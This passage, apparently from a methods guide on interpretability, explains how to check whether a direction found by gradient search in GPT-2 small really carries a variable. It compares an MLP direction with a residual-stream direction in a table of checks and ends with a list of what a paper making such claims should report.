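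This evidence also concerns connections, but two experiments described earlier come closer to testing the search for directions. In networks trained to store the variables of one algorithm, linear maps could distinguish that algorithm from an equivalent one, but flexible maps largely could not. When researchers planted false pathways in language models, DAS often used them. Both results suggest that a search can find the true mechanism when it is easy to reach, but will also return another one that achieves a low loss.

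### Applying the checks to two directions

Makelov and colleagues found two directions in GPT-2 small that show how the checks work together. One is in the layer 8 MLP, and the other is in the residual stream just after that layer.

| Check | MLP direction | Residual-stream direction |
|---|---|---|
| Does it vary with name order? | Yes, but mainly along the part that the next matrix erases | Yes, strongly |
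| Do earlier components write it? | The known position heads write the signal to the residual stream, which the MLP receives | The known position heads write it directly |
| Do later components read it? | Removing the part they can't read cuts the effect from 46.7% to 13.5% | Removing the part the name mover heads can't read cuts it only from 140.7% to 127.5% |
| Does the whole site matter? | Copying the whole activation gives −8% | Copying the whole activation gives 123.6% |
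| Does it work on new inputs? | Partly, with new names, objects, places and a new template | Yes, on the same test |

The MLP direction passes a simple version of the first check because its projection separates the two orders. It also passes the second because information about the order reaches the MLP from the right heads. It first clearly fails when we check what later components read, because most of its effect depends on variation that they never receive in ordinary runs.

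Copying the whole activation confirms the failure. The transfer test would not have revealed it, because the direction's partial effect carried over to new sentences.

The residual-stream direction passes each check. Makelov and colleagues also studied how it behaves on ordinary web text, which they regard as further validation. It has a larger effect than the gradient direction, even though the name mover heads respond most strongly to the gradient direction. They suggest this is because the residual-stream direction also influences other heads, including the backup name movers.

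For a task without a known circuit, a researcher could find the writers by splitting the residual stream into its terms and the readers by path patching. The researcher should identify these components on one set of sentences and test them on another, to avoid choosing components just because they fit the desired explanation.

### What should a paper report?

A paper that claims a network uses a variable found by gradient search should report at least the following:

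- the class of map, the number of dimensions and, for a general linear map, the directions along which it reads and writes
- the layer, token and component, how many other sites the researchers tried, and the effect of copying the whole activation at the chosen site
- the scores of null controls that had the same search budget
- the effect of removing the direction and its parts, compared with random removals, and any sign that later components compensated
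- the components that write and read the direction, with evidence that its ordinary variation reaches the readers
- the results of using the fixed direction on new templates and task variants, including the cases where it failed
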